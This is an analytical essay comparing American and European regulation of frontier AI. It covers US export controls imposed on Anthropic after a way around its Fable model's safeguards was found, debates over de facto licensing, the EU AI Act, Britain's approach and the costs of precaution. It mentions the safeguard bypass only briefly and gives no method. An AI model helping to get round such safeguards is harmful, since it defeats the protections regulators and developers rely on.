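The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic restored access the next day. The company promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release, and agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of scoring how serious a bypass is.

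### Whether the United States now licenses AI models

Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. He had made the full argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. He points out that two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government allowed a general release in July. Conner thinks no developer could treat such a request as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

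Some analysts on the right agree. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) says events have proved its writer right to call the executive order an involuntary approval system when Trump signed it.

"Licensing" may be the wrong word. A licensing authority normally publishes its criteria, and companies know whether they must apply. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but has kept it secret, and Conner himself lists unanswered questions about which models it covers. The legal scholar J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that the president could lawfully create a mandatory scheme only under an existing law or a new one from Congress. The export controls did rest on an existing law, and for 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access. But that law was written to keep sensitive goods from adversaries, not to judge whether a product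 is safe.

It may be more accurate to say that the US government can block a release when it chooses, without having to explain its standard. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this a "shadow AI policy". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create an open process based on technical facts. The European Commission's powers are closer to such a process. It can make a developer reduce a risk only after its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and the developer can challenge the decision in court. In the United States, Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review.

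### Which side acted first, and on what evidence

The United States imposed the first binding duty aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act more than a month later. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Europe's duties took effect. The United States was later the first to force a frontier model off the market, seven weeks before the European Union's AI Office gained the power to do so.

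| Measure | Date | Main evidence | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | October 2023 to January 2025 | Expected risk | Executive order under existing law |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | From August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Expected risk | Legislation |
| Trump's testing framework | Ordered in June 2026 | Hacking ability of Mythos | Executive order, voluntary |
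| Export controls on Anthropic | 12 to 30 June 2026 | A way around Fable's safeguards | Official decision under existing law |
| EU ban on nudification apps | From December 2026 | Observed harm | Legislation |

Neither government waited for observed harm before acting on catastrophic risk. Europe acted on the weakest evidence, adopting its rules in 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. The Trump administration waited for evidence of a dangerous ability, but then took the most restrictive step in the table, on evidence it never published. The Commission's guidelines from 2000 call for a scientific evaluation and a proportionate measure. It is hard to say whether the June order would have met those requirements, but an official following them would at least have had to show the evaluation.

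The demand for observed harm describes some members of Congress and trade groups better than it describes the American government as a whole. Vogel's account is partly right. Europe has a law and Congress has not passed one, probably in part because of the deadlock he described, but presidents still acted without Congress.

Legislation and official discretion fail in different ways. The Commerce Department could act within days of a model's release and reverse its decision within weeks, which is useful if the danger turns out to be small. But Biden's reporting duty ended just as easily, without anyone having shown that it was unnecessary. The European Union took more than five years to go from first draft to enforcement, and it would need new legislation to repeal its rules. That makes mistakes in the rules hard to correct, but it also makes it hard for one new leader to abandon rules that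 are sound.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain's approach as less cautious than the European Union's but more willing to address risks than America's. In 2022 the British government told regulators to concentrate on serious concerns "rather than hypothetical or low risks". A year later it set up an institute to test frontier models, but Britain still has no law governing how companies develop them. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that the compact should come before a British AI law.

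### Whether Europe's technology sector shows the cost of precaution

Opponents of early rules often point out that Europe has few large technology companies. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in a 2024 report for the European Commission that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. He blamed regulation, but also a market divided along national lines and a shortage of money for growing companies. Comparing Europe with the United States cannot show how much each of these causes contributed.

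The AI Act in particular came too late to explain the gap. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were leading companies before the Commission wrote its first draft. The law also applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, so an American developer has the same duties there as a French one. It may still hurt European companies more, because they usually start by selling at home, while an American company can grow large before it enters Europe.

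European regulation has delayed some AI products, which is a real drawback, but precautions against catastrophe did not cause these delays. Google released its Bard chatbot in the European Union about four months after its American launch because it was dealing with a privacy regulator. Apple held back several AI features there in 2024 and blamed a competition law.

America's discretionary approach also has drawbacks. Fable's users lost access for more than two weeks without warning, and an article in War on the Rocks argues that unpredictable interruptions push customers and governments towards Chinese models. Nobody has measured how many have switched. A company can plan for a strict rule published in advance, but it can do little to prepare for a letter that arrives on a Friday evening. The burden of a precaution therefore depends partly on how predictable it is, which a comparison of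 strictness alone would miss.

The comparison is even less useful for judging the benefits of precaution. If a terrorist used an American model to start a pandemic, Europeans would die too, however careful their own regulators had been. And if European rules made a company secure its models better everywhere, Americans would also be safer. Europe and the United States could therefore have similar safety records even if Europe's rules had reduced the risk.

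Economists could learn more about the drawbacks of European regulation by measuring how long European customers wait for a model after its American launch, and whether the wait has grown since August 2026. They would still have to separate the effect of the AI Act from that of privacy and competition law.
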